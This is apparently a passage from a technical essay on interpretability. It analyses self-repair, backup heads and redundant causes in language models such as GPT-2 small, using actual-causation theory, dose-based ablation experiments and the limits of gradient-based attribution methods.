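Co-ablation beat random choice in every model, but it did worse than ordinary single ablation in three of them, and a gradient-based method did slightly better on average across model families. These results show that the chosen heads matter once the main induction heads are gone, but not that they are backups, since a head that mattered just as much before their removal would also do well on this test.

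### Applying the results to one prompt

Researchers can run any of these experiments on a single prompt, but nearly all the published figures for the indirect-object task are averages. Gong and colleagues did count individual answers in one result. After they removed the three name movers and all eight backups, GPT-2 small still ranked the right name above the wrong one on 71% of prompts. On those prompts, the eleven heads fail the but-for test even as a group. On most of the others, removing the heads must have changed the answer, since the intact model almost always ranks the right name higher.

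The freezing test resembles the main condition of the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, with the frozen heads as the witness. Removing the name movers leaves an average margin of 2.29, and also freezing the documented backups reduces it to about 1.7. "Mary" would still beat "John" on a typical prompt, so the name movers would not count as a cause of that outcome with this witness. If every other component and the final rescaling stayed as they were in the intact run, removing the name movers' 2.52 logits would reduce the average margin to about 0.05. The answer would then probably change on many prompts and stay the same on many others. Whether the name movers caused "Mary" to beat "John" in a given sentence can therefore depend on both the sentence and the choice of witness.

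The co-ablation score needs adapting to explain why "Mary" scored higher than "John" in one sentence. It measures changes to the whole distribution over tokens, so a head could score highly by altering the probabilities of words that were never plausible answers. Less than 1% of each backup head's measured effect lay in the direction that separates the two names. It would be better to measure how each head's contribution to the margin between the names changes, and then freeze the heads whose contributions change.

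## Whether self-repair is preemption

When experimenters remove the name movers from GPT-2 small and "Mary" still scores higher than "John", the ablation can't establish that the name movers preempted the backup heads, because the later heads may already have been doing something in the normal run. The word "backup" suggests preemption, in which the name movers would be like Suzy, who throws, and the backup heads like Billy, who lowers his arm because she threw.

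### Three readings of the same recovery

If self-repair is early preemption, the primary head keeps a later component switched off. Ablating the later component in the normal run would then change nothing. As the experimenter gradually scaled down the primary head's output, the later component would stay off at first and then switch on abruptly.

On the partial-overdetermination reading, both components support the answer in the normal run, but their combined effect levels off, as with the earlier neurons A₁ and A₂, which each raised B to 0.95 alone and to 0.99 together. The later component would then have a positive effect even in the normal run, and this effect would grow as the primary head weakened.

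On the third reading, the released-opposition reading, the later component already counteracts the primary head's signal and does so less when the signal weakens.

| Reading | Later component's effect in the normal run | Response as the primary signal weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | none | none at first, then a jump |
| Partial overdetermination | positive | gradual growth |
| Released opposition | negative | opposition shrinks in proportion |

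A small change to the invented network with a backup shows why ordinary ablation can't separate these readings. In that network, P writes 3 to the margin Y = P + B, the answer is right if Y is above 1, and B equals 2.4 − 0.8P for every value of P from 0 to 3. Changing the constant 2.4 gives the other two cases:

| Formula for B | Reading | B in the normal run | Y in the normal run | Y after ablating P |
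|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 − 0.8P | released opposition | −1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 2.4 − 0.8P | early preemption | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 3.6 − 0.8P | partial overdetermination | 1.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

Ablating P lowers the margin by 0.6 and raises B by 2.4 in all three networks. B rises with the same slope in each, so a gradual rise doesn't rule out a dormant backup. A sudden jump would be good evidence of early preemption, but these networks differ only in what B does while P is intact.

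### Heads that suppress repeated words

The clearest case of released opposition is L10H7, one of GPT-2 small's two negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* explains what this head does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. L10H7 responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

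The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token one of the ten that L10H7 suppresses most. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions.

In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary" and L10H7, one of two negative name movers, suppresses that prediction. Ablating the name movers leaves L10H7 with less to suppress, which offsets part of the ablation's effect. This explains why the two negative name movers account for a substantial share of the self-repair on this task, although both were already active before the ablation.

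Other work also suggests that such suppression is general. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce earlier findings about heads that help a model state a fact when the prompt contradicts it. They concluded that these heads suppress copying in general, because strengthening them can also suppress correct facts.

According to *Copy Suppression*, when the name movers copy a name, the negative heads pay more attention to that name and the backup name movers pay less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backups attend to "Mary" and copy it more. In the normal run, the backups have no large negative effect that the removal could reduce.

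The two kinds of head also seem to respond to different parts of the name movers' output. The researchers removed the part that directly raises the right name's logit, and passed this change only to the later heads' queries, which determine where a head attends. Most backup heads' contributions hardly changed, so some other part of the output must control them. The researchers could not say what that part represents.

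As a group, the backups fit partial overdetermination better than preemption. Reduced attention sounds like preemption because the name movers hold the backups back, but they do so only partly. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, yet in their own measurements the eight heads together already supported the right name in the normal run. Strict overdetermination doesn't quite fit either, because the backups themselves contribute more after the ablation, whereas A₁ and A₂ keep the same activations and only their effects change.

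Individual heads vary more than the group total suggests. In measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, for example, the backup head L11H2 counted against the correct name on average until the name movers were removed.

### Removing the signal by degrees

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, from October 2026, makes the strongest case for released opposition. The researchers asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

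Instead of deleting the core, the researchers adjusted it by degrees. If a core neuron has the activation a(x) on the actual prompt and a(x′) on its partner, let m be their midpoint and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The researchers then set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal activation, at 0 its activation is the same for the true and false statements, and at −1 it takes the activation it normally has on the partner statement. For example, if the neuron's activation is normally 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, doses of 1, 0 and −1 set its activation on the true statement to 5, 3 and 1.

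Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. In this example, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −1.5, which goes beyond a full swap. The dose from mean ablation also varies between prompts. For the name mover L9H6 in GPT-2 small, it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs. Some of the variation in self-repair between prompts could therefore come from differences in dose.

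At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later unit r contributed to the margin. They did this by replacing its activation with the one it has on the partner prompt, where they had adjusted the core by the same amount in the opposite direction. If E is the resulting fall in the margin, a positive E means that the unit supports the right verdict. They found that E roughly follows a straight line:

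E(λ) = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at the neutral dose, and γ is the slope. The paper calls a unit a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive. One counterweight is a neuron in Gemma-2-9B that promotes the word "wrong". On true statements, it lowered the margin by 1.42 logits in the normal run and raised it by 0.47 at a dose of −1.

The researchers chose units whose weights strongly promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity. Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. Because the units were chosen for their vocabulary, these proportions don't show how common counterweights are in a whole network.

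The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a unit's range of responses. The weights also partly predicted the size of the slope. Units that read the residual stream in directions close to the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This measure could not predict whether a unit would be a counterweight or a relay.

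They repeated the experiment on the indirect-object task, treating the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7's slope was −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. The other six were five backup name movers and L10H0, one of the three primary name movers.

The second negative name mover, L11H10, at first had a curved response, but it became nearly straight when the researchers adjusted L10H7 along with the core. L11H10 had apparently been responding to the name movers largely through L10H7, so what looks like one head's response to an ablation can depend on another head's response.

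The researchers checked three counterweights, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found that rescaling by the final normalisation step could account for at most 4.5% of the change in the counterweights' contributions. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's much larger estimate, because these experiments swapped one signal for another, which need not shorten the residual stream. The researchers say that their result doesn't carry over to deletion.

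### What a negative slope leaves open

The paper concludes that apparent self-repair is the release of a response already present in the normal run. This is convincing for units like the Gemma neuron, which clearly opposed the right verdict before any intervention on the core. It is less convincing for counterweights in general, because the definition of a counterweight concerns only the slope.

A unit's contribution in the normal run is its own contribution plus its slope, γ. One attention direction in Mistral has an own contribution of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so it supported the right verdict by about 0.22 logits in the normal run. The paper still counts it as a counterweight. A Mistral neuron with an own contribution of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093 contributed almost nothing. Both resemble B in the toy networks, where the slope is negative whether B opposes the answer, supports it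 or does nothing. The negative slopes of the five backup heads are therefore compatible with partial overdetermination, and Gong and colleagues' measurements support that reading for the heads as a group.

The straight line is weaker evidence than it appears. The test doses lay between the doses used for fitting, so any smooth curve might have predicted them well. A quadratic curve did better than the line. Its total squared error, scaled by measurement uncertainty, was 1,188, compared with 7,501 for the line. The researchers acknowledge that their test shows a smooth response but doesn't single out a straight line.

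Averages could also hide sudden jumps. Each fit combined 478 to 598 pairs of prompts per model. Suppose a backup is off until the dose falls below some threshold, and the threshold differs between prompts. The backup's contribution would jump on each prompt, but if the thresholds were spread evenly, its average contribution would rise in a straight line. Averaging could also hide jumps behind the gradual response that Gong and colleagues found when they turned down the name movers. To explain one answer, a researcher would have to vary the dose on that prompt and look at the resulting curve.

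*Every Ablation Is a Dose* says that its results don't rule out early preemption. In such a case, which it describes as genuine gating, a component would have almost no effect in the normal run and activate only after an ablation. The main experiments cover one task at one answer position, and the indirect-object test adds only ten heads in one small model.

### Cutting the path to later heads

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured released suppression and other responses separately. They used six Pythia models and the indirect-object task. In each model, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, and then split up the effect on the margin:

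fall in margin = contribution removed − released suppression − response of other components − effect of normalisation

The table gives averages over 2,000 prompts, in logits, with the other components divided into heads and MLPs. A negative number in the last column means the margin rose.

| Model | Contribution removed | Released suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation | Fall in margin |
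|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

No single interpretation of self-repair fits all of these models, even though the task is the same. Released suppression did most of the repair in the smallest model. In the next two, other heads did nearly all of it, and the three largest models repaired much less. After ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, other components restored 0.51 logits and released suppression restored 0.32.

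Part of the difference arises because the 410M model had more suppression to release. In the normal run, the suppressing heads lowered the margin by about 1.1 logits in that model and by only 0.2 in the 12B model.

A second experiment tested what the later heads respond to. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads suppressed less, as they do after an ordinary ablation. The backup heads hardly changed or contributed slightly less, although an ordinary ablation had made them contribute more.

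This is the best evidence that the two responses have different mechanisms. The suppressing heads respond directly to the retrieval heads' signal, while the backup heads seem to respond to changes elsewhere that the loss of that signal causes. This difference counts against explaining all self-repair by a direct link between the removed head and each head that compensates.

The experiment doesn't show that the backups were preempted, since a head that was already contributing could also respond to indirect changes. The result also may not apply to GPT-2 small, where the weights suggest that the name movers directly reduce the backups' attention to names. The division in the table is imperfect too, because Gupta and colleagues counted only two heads per model as suppressors. If any other head or neuron opposed the answer and then opposed it less, its change appears as a response of other components.

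Net responses can also understate how much backup heads contribute. In the 12B model, the heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups together restored only 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues held 34 backup heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.30. They suggest that helpful and harmful changes may partly cancel out, though they have not tested this.

### What the readings imply about the primary head

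Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, P is an actual cause of the right answer in both of the first two toy networks. In the released-opposition version, B is −1.2 in the normal run. Ablating P lets B rise to 1.2, which keeps the answer right. If we ablate P and freeze B at −1.2, the margin falls to −1.2 and the answer is wrong, so P is a cause with B as the witness. With a dormant backup, the same test gives a margin of 0, and P is again a cause.

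Partial overdetermination can change the verdict. In the third network, B contributes 1.2 in the normal run, so ablating P and freezing B leaves a margin of 1.2. The answer is still right, so P isn't a cause by itself. If we can also set B to 0, P and B are a joint cause. But if B equalled 3.2 − 0.8P, it would contribute only 0.8 in the normal run, and P would be a cause by itself again. The verdict depends on whether B's normal contribution is enough for the answer, and how steeply B responds to P doesn't matter.

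The dispute between preemption and released opposition therefore matters more for how we describe B than for whether P caused the answer. It also matters for editing the network. Removing B alone gives a margin of 3 in all three toy networks, which is higher than the original margin if B was an opponent, the same if B was dormant, and lower if B was already contributing.

Released opposition alone also can't keep an answer right. Suppose B only opposes P and equals −0.4P. The normal margin is again 1.8, but ablating P reduces both P and B to 0, so the answer is wrong and P passes the ordinary but-for test. If the answer stays right after the ablation, something must be supporting it. This can be the opposing component, switching to support the answer, as B does in the first toy network and the Gemma neuron does at a dose of −1. It can also be other components, such as the eight backups in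 GPT-2 small.

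## Outputs produced by many small or redundant contributions

GPT-2 small still usually ranked the right name above the wrong one after Gong and colleagues had removed eleven name-copying heads. Sometimes an answer has so many sources of support that removing even a large group of components doesn't change it. A simple model of such cases is an election in which components vote for tokens.

### Nine votes when five are enough

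Suppose nine attention heads each add 1 to the margin of "Mary" over "John" when on and 0 when off, and no head affects another. The rest of the network contributes −4.5. With all nine heads on, the margin is 4.5, and the network outputs "Mary" as long as at least five are on.

Removing one head leaves eight votes, which is still enough, so no single head passes the but-for test, even with the other heads held at their actual values. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, a cause must therefore be a set of five heads, the smallest number whose removal leaves too few votes. There are 126 ways to choose five heads from nine, so there are 126 joint causes, and each head belongs to 70 of them.

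Under the original definition, the analyst can switch off four other heads before testing a given head. All five remaining heads are then needed, so each of the nine heads is a cause by itself. This list of causes is shorter but, as in Halpern's forest fire, it would be the same if all nine heads had been needed to produce "Mary".

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade causes by how close they came to being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other variables that the analyst must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. Then

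degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

and anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. Each of the nine heads becomes decisive once four others are off, so its degree is 1/5. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), this measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. The degrees add up to 1.8 for the nine heads and to 6 for the majority in the 6–5 vote, so they are not shares of the outcome.

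They don't measure the size of a contribution either. Suppose three heads write 3, 2 and 2, for a total of 7. Their degrees depend on the total that the answer needs:

| Total needed | Degree of the head that writes 3 | Degree of each head that writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. In the nine-head network, a degree of 1/5 for every head means that the answer stays the same if any four are lost. This is useful to someone pruning a network, but it doesn't explain what any particular head did.

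Freezing a variable at its actual value doesn't count as a change. A primary head with a dormant backup therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, because the answer depends on it once the backup is frozen at zero. Two active heads that are each enough for the answer have a degree of 1/2 each. The measure separates preemption from overdetermination only if the analyst accepts the frozen state as a legitimate test. Chockler and Halpern consider ruling out the state in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly accurate throw misses. Suzy's degree then falls from 1 to 1/2, because the analyst has to cancel Billy's throw instead, which counts as a change. The invented network with heads P and B has no equivalent of Billy's throw to cancel, so the same restriction would reduce P's degree from 1 to 0.

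They also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Averaging responsibility over prompts can likewise give the same score to heads that behave differently. A head that decides one answer in ten and does nothing otherwise has an average degree of responsibility of 1/10, and so does a head that is always one of ten active heads, each of which would have been enough to produce the answer.

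### Votes for the losing side

*Actual causation and simple voting scenarios* (Livengood, 2013) also uses elections to criticize the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions. In one case, Jack and Jill live in a district that the Republican wins by a huge majority, and neither of them votes. Jack would normally have voted Republican but knew he wasn't needed, while Jill would normally have voted Democrat but was disgusted with politics. If enough Republican voters had switched sides, a Democratic vote from either Jack or Jill would have changed the result. The definitions therefore count both abstentions as causes of the Republican victory, without distinguishing Jack's from Jill's.

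Livengood also gave the example of the election that A won with 17 votes to B's 2 and C's 0, in which the earlier definitions count votes for B as causes of A's victory. Degrees of responsibility barely distinguish these votes from votes for A. A vote for A has a degree of 1/8, because seven other A voters must switch to B before one more such switch stops A from winning. A vote for B has a degree of 1/9, because eight A voters must switch to C before a B voter's switch to C does the same.

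The modified definition excludes the B votes in that election, but in other elections it can include a B vote in a cause of A's victory. Suppose A gets 4 votes, B gets 1 and C gets 1. If one A voter and the B voter both switch to C, A and C tie at 3, but either switch alone would leave A the winner. These two votes are therefore a joint cause of A's victory, although one of them was for B.

A head that supports "John" could likewise be part of a cause of the output "Mary" if patching can redirect its support to a third name. Only removing its support for "John" couldn't change the output from "Mary", as long as no other component changes its contribution as a result. An analyst who finds that such a head is part of a cause should check whether the finding depends on redirecting the head's support.

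Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, replies that the model should reflect how firmly people hold their preferences. If Jack would never vote Democrat and Jill would never vote Republican, the analyst can treat those preferences as fixed. Jill's abstention is then a cause and Jack's isn't. Halpern adds that political analysts explain a close vote by pointing to the swing voters, not to loyal supporters.

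A less drastic option is to rank some votes as more normal than others, but people may disagree about the ranking. *Causality, Harm, and Elections* (Lang, 2026) considers whether Ralph Nader's candidacy caused George W. Bush to beat Al Gore in 2000, assuming that Gore would otherwise have won. Under a normality-based definition, the candidacy was a cause if not running was more normal for Nader, but not if running was normal, as someone could argue from his 1996 run.

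Activation patching fixes some votes, because it can't change the output of a head that writes the same thing on both prompts. Suppose four of the nine heads are like this. "Mary" then needs just one vote from the other five, so those five together are the only joint cause, instead of one of 126. If five heads are fixed, "Mary" wins whatever the experimenter patches, so the experimenter finds no cause. The five fixed heads still supplied more than half the votes, and a person asking where the answer came from would want to know about them.

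### Why a margin can be additive when the token is overdetermined

Removing any one of the nine heads lowers the margin by exactly 1, so the heads are redundant only if the outcome being explained is the chosen token and the margin is large enough that removing one head doesn't change that token.

The rest of the network determines how large the margin is. In the next table, its contribution varies while the nine heads stay the same.

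| Contribution of the rest | Margin | Votes needed | Heads in each cause | Number of causes | Degree of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| −6.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 84 | 1/3 |
| −4.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 126 | 1/5 |
| −2.5 | 6.5 | 3 | 7 | 36 | 1/7 |
| −0.5 | 8.5 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1/9 |

Additive contributions can also look redundant when their effects are measured in probabilities. If "Mary" and "John" are the only candidates, a margin of m gives "Mary" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m). When the rest of the network contributes −4.5 to the margin, removing one head lowers this probability only from 98.9% to 97.1%. After four heads have been removed, removing a fifth lowers it from 62.2% to 37.8%.

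Overdetermined tokens are probably common, since any token with a comfortable margin built from small contributions is overdetermined. It is harder to establish whether components duplicate one another, so that removing one hardly changes even the margin. Mueller meant this kind of overdetermination when he wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown it in a large language model.

### Facts and sums built from partial answers

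Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up the Facts* that when language models complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", contributions from several components add together. Some attention heads respond mainly to the subject and raise the logits of words associated with the Colosseum, whether or not they are countries. Others respond to the relation and raise the logits of many country names. Some heads do both, and MLPs also contribute. The correct answer gets the highest logit because several components raise it, though each contribution may be too weak to produce the answer alone.

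Additive contributions of this kind can make each source necessary for the chosen token. In this invented example, the entries are additions to each word's logit:

| Source | Italy | Rome | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MLPs | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the MLPs, "Italy" scores 4 and its rivals score 2. Removing the subject heads leaves "Italy" tied with "France", and removing the relation heads leaves it tied with "Rome", so both groups pass the but-for test. With the MLPs, "Italy" still wins if any one source is removed. It also wins if both groups of heads are removed, because its rivals lose their support too. The MLPs contribute least to "Italy", but they are now part of both joint causes, one with the subject heads and the other with the relation heads.

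Arithmetic seems to work in a similar way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues traced much of language models' accuracy on simple problems to neurons that each apply a rough rule. For example, a neuron might respond when a number falls in a certain range and make the answers that fit more likely. The right answer gets support from many of these rules, none of which identifies it alone. As in the nine-head election, ablating any one neuron may leave the answer unchanged.

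*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) later traced this kind of combination on a single prompt, where Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, and another works out that it ends in 5. Neither is enough alone, because the rough size also fits 94 and the last digit also fits 85. If these paths are the only support for 95, each is a but-for cause of the answer, even if no single neuron within either path is.

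### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for duplication in the connections between components. Besides AND and OR gates, they considered ADDER gates, in which a component adds up the signals it receives.

All three can arise from the same sum. Let x be the sum of two heads' outputs, each 1 when the head is active and 0 when it is ablated, and let ReLU be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a slightly simplified version of their toy network, the receiver computes one of these functions:

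| Gate | Receiver's output | Both heads active | One head active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Noising misses connections in OR gates and denoising misses those in AND gates, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's two cases. Chen and colleagues argue that both methods find the connections in ADDER gates. A search that permanently removes connections one at a time does slightly better on a two-way OR gate. It discards the first connection as unimportant, then keeps the second because the gate now depends on it, so the search order determines which connection it reports.

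Chen and colleagues sorted the connections in GPT-2 small by finding one circuit by noising and another of similar size by denoising. They classed connections that appeared only in the noising circuit as AND, only in the denoising circuit as OR, and in both as ADDER. They tested the classes on the indirect-object task by removing either one or two connections of the same class into the same component, and used KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities moved.

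In AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. In OR gates, removing one had little effect, and in ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The definitions predict these patterns, but the test is partly circular because a connection enters the OR class only if noising failed to select it, which usually means that removing it alone has little effect.

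KL divergence also makes additive contributions look more like OR gates. In the nine-head network, with "Mary" and "John" as the only candidates, removing one head produces a KL divergence of 0.008. Removing two produces 0.046, about six times as much, although each head removed lowers the margin by the same amount.

Better evidence comes from removing whole circuits. Chen and colleagues compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits of the same size found by both noising and denoising. Across three tasks and three search methods, removing the circuits found with both damaged the model noticeably more. With two of the methods, the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's normal behaviour about equally well. Noising had therefore missed connections that could help sustain the behaviour after the noising circuit was removed.

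Repeated searches also varied more when they used noising alone. The difference was large for one method that learns which connections to keep. On the indirect-object task, two 1,000-connection circuits that this method found with noising alone differed, on average, by about 90 more connections than two it found with the combined approach. A search that chose arbitrarily among connections that can replace one another would produce this kind of variation.

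The functions of the connected heads support the same interpretation. Nearly every OR gate in the indirect-object circuit received signals from heads with the same function. For example, S-inhibition heads received interchangeable signals from several induction heads. AND gates mostly combined different functions, such as when an induction head required input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. The three name movers fed the final output through an ADDER gate, so a circuit can contain duplicated signals in its middle layers and still add separate contributions at the end.

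The OR connections are probably not inactive backups, because denoising can't detect a component that is off on both prompts. But the results don't show that the receiver uses all the signals in an OR gate. It might use one and not another, as in the earlier example of heads Z and Q.

Chen and colleagues have made Mueller's kind of overdetermination more plausible in a language model, but they haven't demonstrated it for a particular answer. They classified connections by effects averaged over a task and measured changes in the final output rather than in the receiving component. They also can't determine how common OR gates are, because the proportion depended on the search method. The greedy search returned similar numbers of all three kinds of connection, while the other two returned far fewer OR connections.

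### When joint effects differ from the sum

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* reports how removing layer 5 features from Geneformer, the single-cell model mentioned earlier, changed the activations of layer 17 features, not the model's final predictions. When three features were removed together, 94.1% of the effects were smaller than the sum of the features' separate effects. On average, removing three features from the same biological pathway had 59% of the summed effect, compared with about 74% for pairs.

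The paper interprets joint effects smaller than the sum of the individual effects as deep redundancy, and concludes that the features don't form gates that need several inputs at once. The conclusion about gates doesn't follow, because AND gates also make joint effects smaller than the sum. Overdetermination would make them larger than the sum, and that pattern was almost absent. The results show that the features' effects overlap, but are evidence against strict overdetermination among the features tested.

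Shared function is also a doubtful explanation because the one group that mixed features from different pathways had a joint effect of 56% of the sum of their individual effects, about the same as for features from a single pathway. The experiment covered only eight groups of three, so it can't show how the rest of the model behaves.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, changed pairs of attention heads or MLP layers in GPT-2 small on tests of gender bias. The joint effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Their measure, the proportional change in the ratio of two continuations' probabilities, can produce such differences by itself. Suppose each continuation is one token, and changing either of two heads multiplies the ratio by 1.5. Each change then has an effect of 0.5. Together they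 multiply the ratio by 2.25, an effect of 1.25 instead of 1, even though their contributions to the logits add. If one change multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and the other by 0.5, the joint effect is −0.25 instead of 0.

Accuracy has a similar drawback. In the small sorting transformers described earlier, removing a whole group of components reduced accuracy far more than removing them one at a time. The components might duplicate one another, or each might contribute separately to a margin that is larger than a correct output requires.

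Measurements in logits avoid this ambiguity. Even by this stricter measure, the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small are partly redundant, because Gong and colleagues found that removing them together lowered the margin by about twice the sum of their separate effects. Unlike the nine heads in the election, the backups change their contributions when the name movers are removed.

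## Why gradients miss redundant causes

Testing components one at a time is practical in GPT-2 small but not in a large model. Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, and patching each one takes its own forward pass (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, *AtP*, 2024). Researchers therefore often estimate effects from gradients, which takes much less computation. These estimates miss redundant causes for the same reason that single ablations do, and they also miss some but-for causes.

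### A but-for test with a very small change

The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly and everything after it runs as usual. It is therefore a but-for test with an infinitesimal change. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, uses this slope to predict the effect of a full patch. If a is a component's activation on the clean prompt, a′ is its activation on the corrupted one and M is the output measure, then

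estimated effect = (a′ − a) × gradient of M at a

For a pair of prompts, the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. The estimate is exact if M is linear between a and a′, but otherwise it can be too large or too small. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the method to connections and found that the estimates matched real patching only weakly (R² = 0.27). For one outlying connection, the output curved on the way to the corrupted value, so the initial slope overstated the effect.

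### Saturation

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate a more serious failure with a small network that computes

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

When both inputs are 1, their sum is 2 and f is 1.

| Change | Effect on f |
|---|---|
| Change either input slightly | 0 |
| Set x₁ to 0 | 0 |
| Set x₂ to 0 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | −1 |

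This is the same function as Chen and colleagues' OR gate. The inputs are more than enough to bring the output to its maximum, so f is flat around their actual values and both gradients are 0. In this sense, saturation is the local form of overdetermination.

Saturation and overdetermination can each occur without the other, though. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with only one input, f = min(1, x), where x is 2. The gradient is 0 because the function has levelled off, but setting x to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0, so ablation finds a cause that the gradient misses. In the nine-head election, the choice of "Mary" is overdetermined but nothing is saturated, and the margin has a gradient of 1 for every head.

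Differentiating the choice of token instead of the margin wouldn't help. If the outcome is 1 when the model chooses "Mary" and 0 otherwise, its slope is 0 everywhere except at the tie, where it is undefined. A head whose removal would change the answer then has a gradient of 0, and so does a head that has no effect on the output. A head can therefore have a zero gradient because it is redundant, because the threshold is far away, or because it is irrelevant.

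### Averaging along a path

Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, compares the actual run with a run on a chosen reference input. In its simplest form, it replaces the slope of each non-linear step with the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. If both inputs are 0 in the reference run, x₁ + x₂ rises by 2 while f rises by 1, a ratio of 0.5. Each input rises by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5.

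Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the ordinary gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

On the path from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α. The gradient for each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5, where the inputs sum to 1, and 0 after that, so each input again scores 0.5.

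This works because both inputs change together, as in a joint ablation. If x₁ alone rises from 0 to 1 while x₂ stays at 1, f never changes and x₁ scores 0. Similarly, in a language model, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) moves the whole input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, so redundant components can weaken together. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead uses a version that changes one head at a time. With enough steps, its result approaches the effect of patching that head alone, which can be small when another head is redundant with it.

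### What the scores leave out

The scores from integrated gradients are shares that add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline, as long as the function has no jumps. A share of 0.5 doesn't show what kind of cause an input was, because each input gets 0.5 at (1, 1) both from an OR gate and from the product x₁ × x₂, which works as an AND gate.

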